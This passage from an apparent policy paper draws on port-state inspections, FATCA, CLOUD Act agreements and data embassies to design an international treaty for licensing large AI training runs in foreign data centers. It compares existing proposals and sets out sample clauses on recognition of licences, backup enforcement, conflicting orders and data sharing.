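Shipping has a backup that does not depend on the responsible state's cooperation. The state whose flag a ship flies must make sure it is safe, but other states can inspect the ship when it enters their ports. European governments strengthened these inspections after the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany in 1978.

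Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, which now covers Canada and most of coastal Europe, an inspector starts with the ship's certificates and looks further if there are clear grounds for doubt. The port can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. Members share the results, inspect risky ships more often and ban repeat offenders. They also treat ships from states outside the safety treaties no more favourably than ships from states that have joined them, so an owner cannot avoid the rules by choosing a non-member's flag.

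The Paris system carries out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4% lead to a detention. The system works because most commercial ships need to use these ports. It has much less power over the tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil under false flags and avoid these ports.

A member state could demand proof of a licence when chips bound for a data center pass through its ports, or when the data center's customers seek to sell their models in its market. It could do this even if the state hosting the data center had not joined the treaty. This would not stop a developer that already had enough chips and wanted the model only for its own use.

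### Getting records through the local authority

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. Banks that refused faced a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. But many foreign banks could not report without breaking privacy or bank secrecy laws in their own countries.

The US Treasury solved most of this problem through agreements with more than 100 jurisdictions. In the more common version, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which sends the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In the other version, which Switzerland and Japan accepted, the bank reports directly to the IRS with its government's permission. Each host government thus changed the legal position of its own banks, which a parent company or a foreign court could not have done.

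The system has been much better at collecting data than at using it. In 2018, the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million and was still not ready to enforce the law. Many records lacked valid taxpayer numbers. An AI treaty would need a standard way to identify customers from the start.

It would also need to be faster, because a government has nine months after the end of a calendar year to send the tax data. On that timetable, the records of a training run that ended in March 2027 could reach the headquarters state as late as September 2028. Operators should instead report a large booking before the run begins, and the local authority should pass the report on within a day or two.

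The 2022 protocol on Chinese audits addresses the worry that a local authority might choose what foreign inspectors see. It lets the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, choose which firms and audits to inspect, and allows it to read the complete files and interview staff. Chinese officials help arrange access and take part in the interviews.

In May 2023, the American audit regulator published its first results from inspecting KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. It found serious faults in seven of the eight audits it inspected, so the Chinese authorities had evidently not steered it towards audits without problems. It can also reconsider China's status if access gets worse, which would bring back the threat of delisting. AI inspectors should have the same right to choose which data centers they inspect and when, and the penalty for refusing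 them should be a halt to chip deliveries.

CLOUD Act executive agreements can bypass the local authority. The act already obliges American providers to disclose data they control. The agreements also remove legal barriers on both sides, so police in one country can send an order directly to a provider in the other. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. British orders may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. If a provider objects and the two governments cannot resolve the dispute, the provider's government can decide that the agreement does not cover the order.

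In the first two years of their agreement, Britain sent American providers more than 20,000 orders, nearly all for wiretaps, while the United States sent British providers 63. The numbers differ because the large providers are based in the United States. Under the same arrangement, a host state such as Malaysia could order Microsoft in the United States to disclose who had used a data center in Johor.

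### Data embassies

A host can also give up part of its jurisdiction. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes a data embassy as a data center in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases on servers in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. The arrangement is still in use, but it protects a government's backups and was not designed for renting chips to AI developers.

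Bahrain's 2018 cloud law, which is still in force, extended the idea to commercial customers. It applies the law of a foreign customer's home state to the data the customer stores in Bahrain, and lets that state's courts issue orders about it. Bahrain still controls the building and its electricity, but the customer's home state gains a claim over the data, even if it is neither the host nor the headquarters state.

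Saudi Arabia proposed a more ambitious system in April 2025. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types of hub. A foreign government, called the guest country, would run a private hub for itself. An approved company would run an extended hub under the guest country's laws. A local provider would run a virtual hub, where a foreign state would have jurisdiction over the customer's content. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a hub could be a whole data center or a physically isolated section of one.

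The Saudi government has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that the Council of Ministers would still have to choose a regulator. Despite its title, the draft is about jurisdiction over data and does not regulate AI models.

Malaysia's digital minister and a Swiss state secretary discussed digital embassies at Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). In May, the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) offered governments a framework for such agreements. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* reports that the framework would require a log of every access request by the host state. A treaty could use that log to show whether the host had tried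 to inspect a site and who had refused the request.

Suppose an American firm ran an extended hub in Saudi Arabia with India as the guest country. Saudi Arabia would have given up some of its authority over the site, India might have no inspectors there, and the United States would control only the parent company. An AI treaty should make the guest country responsible for the licence check and require the host to keep the right to count the chips and cut the power. A treaty member should not offer a large AI hub to a government that has not joined the treaty.

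### Which state the AI proposals rely on

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states instead of firms. Each certified state would license AI developers and data centers above a certain size, for example 1,000 high-end chips. The data centers could not serve unlicensed developers or projects. The organisation would audit each state's laws and regulators. If a state lacked inspectors, the organisation could monitor firms for it, but the state would still impose the penalties.

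Certified states could stop selling chips to uncertified states and ban imports of their products that rely on AI. Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring states to adopt both measures to be certified. A state that failed to enforce the system would then risk losing access to other members' markets.

This plan relies mainly on the state with jurisdiction over the firm. That is simple for a Malaysian company in Malaysia, but both Malaysia and the United States have a claim to jurisdiction over Microsoft's data center in Johor. If that data center hosted an unlicensed training run, the organisation would need another rule to decide which state could lose its certificate. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could label a training run military to avoid inspection.

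Heim and colleagues recognise that the laws of the host and headquarters states can conflict. To reduce privacy disputes between allies, they suggest that American cloud firms could report a customer to the allied government where the customer is based, which would exchange some information with the United States. This would give the main role to the customer's home state, which may have no officials near the data center. It would also help little with customers from countries outside the arrangement.

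To bring in more states, Heim and colleagues consider limiting advanced chips to countries that adopt the rules. They also propose a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They expect some governments to resist because looser rules could attract investment, as Ireland's low corporate taxes did. They leave enforcement between countries to further research.

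The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's much stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Each member would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility and update its register of chips at least every 90 days.

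Under the draft treaty, each member would be responsible for the chips "within their jurisdiction". The host would be the natural state to declare a site, but the two most powerful members, the United States and China, would decide what could run there. France would need approval from both for a French company's training run in Paris, which many governments would find hard to accept. It is debatable whether "jurisdiction" includes a foreign subsidiary, as with an American-run data center in a non-member state. The draft would normally deny chips to non-members, though their companies could still rent monitored chips in member states.

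Newer research is mostly about detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares technical ways to verify and enforce an agreement, and deliberately leaves out legal and sovereignty problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines rules for running finished models, describes shared certification as a major advantage of a treaty, but notes that a state needs its neighbours' cooperation to bind operators across the border.

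*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) compares American, European and Chinese rules on the identities and access rights of AI systems. It finds incompatible claims to regulate conduct abroad and no international way to resolve them. Two governments can agree that a run is under way and still disagree about who may stop it, so better detection would not resolve the conflict.

### Clauses for an AI licence treaty

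A treaty would work best if the host state led and the headquarters state acted as backup. The host can enter the building, and its voters can hold its officials to account. The headquarters state can compare the firm's sites and often has the software to stop a run. Both should approve the licence-check system before a large data center opens, much as home and host supervisors both approve a bank's foreign branch. A small host could delegate its inspections.

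The table gives possible wording for the main clauses. The time limits are illustrative.

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Recognition of licences | Each member shall accept another member's licence as its own, unless the treaty body has suspended that member's right to issue licences. |
| Backup | If the host has not stopped an unlicensed run within 72 hours of a warning, the headquarters state shall order the parent company to stop it. |
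| Conflicting orders | If two members give opposite orders about a run, the operator shall hold the run for up to 14 days while the treaty body decides. If the body does not decide in time, the refusal stands. |
| Blocking laws | No member shall punish anyone, or allow a claim for damages against them, for a check, report or refusal that this treaty requires. |
| Data sharing | The host shall share only the licence number, the customer's identity, the computing used and the result of the check. Members shall use this information only to enforce licences. |

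Members can recognise each other's licences only if they agree on what needs one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define the general-purpose models they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations, while South Korea's is 10^26. The treaty should set one threshold for training runs and one way to count the operations. A member could keep a stricter rule for its own territory but could not make other host states enforce it.

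Recognition also depends on trust in the issuing state. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on the AI cooperation agreements they have signed, their rulings on foreign AI providers, and whether their accreditation bodies belong to international recognition schemes. These are useful signs of legal capacity, but a state could have them all and still be unable to work out what 30,000 chips were doing. The treaty body should test a state's inspectors on real data centers before other members have to accept that state's licences.

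The rule on conflicting orders favours safety, because a developer can usually start a delayed run later. But holding 32,000 H100s for a 14-day delay would cost about $21.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. A headquarters state could also abuse the rule to slow its own developers' foreign competitors. If the treaty body found that a state had ordered a refusal without good reason, that state should compensate the developer and the operator.

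The waiver of blocking laws has to cover private lawsuits as well as fines. Sensor's French customer sued under an ordinary sales contract, and China's blocking laws let companies claim damages. Each member should therefore put the waiver into domestic law before it joins. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that later rule changes may breach a host's commitments to investors. The treaty should address this risk too, and members could agree that a fair, non-discriminatory licence check does not entitle an investor to compensation.

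The data-sharing clause covers customers' identities so that members can detect runs split between countries. Governments would worry about misuse, and Heim and colleagues point to China's National Intelligence Law and to American surveillance orders that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. The treaty should keep code, training data and model weights inside the host state, where foreign inspectors could examine them under supervision if the other records did not match. It should also require a log of every search, open to the customer's home state if that state is a member.

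These clauses cannot bind a non-member host, which could still order a member's cloud firm to serve an unlicensed developer. Members could forbid their firms to open large AI sites in countries that will not allow licence checks, much as the Concordat expects supervisors to discourage banking they cannot oversee. At existing sites, the headquarters state could order the parent to use its control plane to block the unlicensed run, and the chip-supplier state could withhold new accelerators. The treaty still could not control a data center that local staff could operate with the chips it already had.
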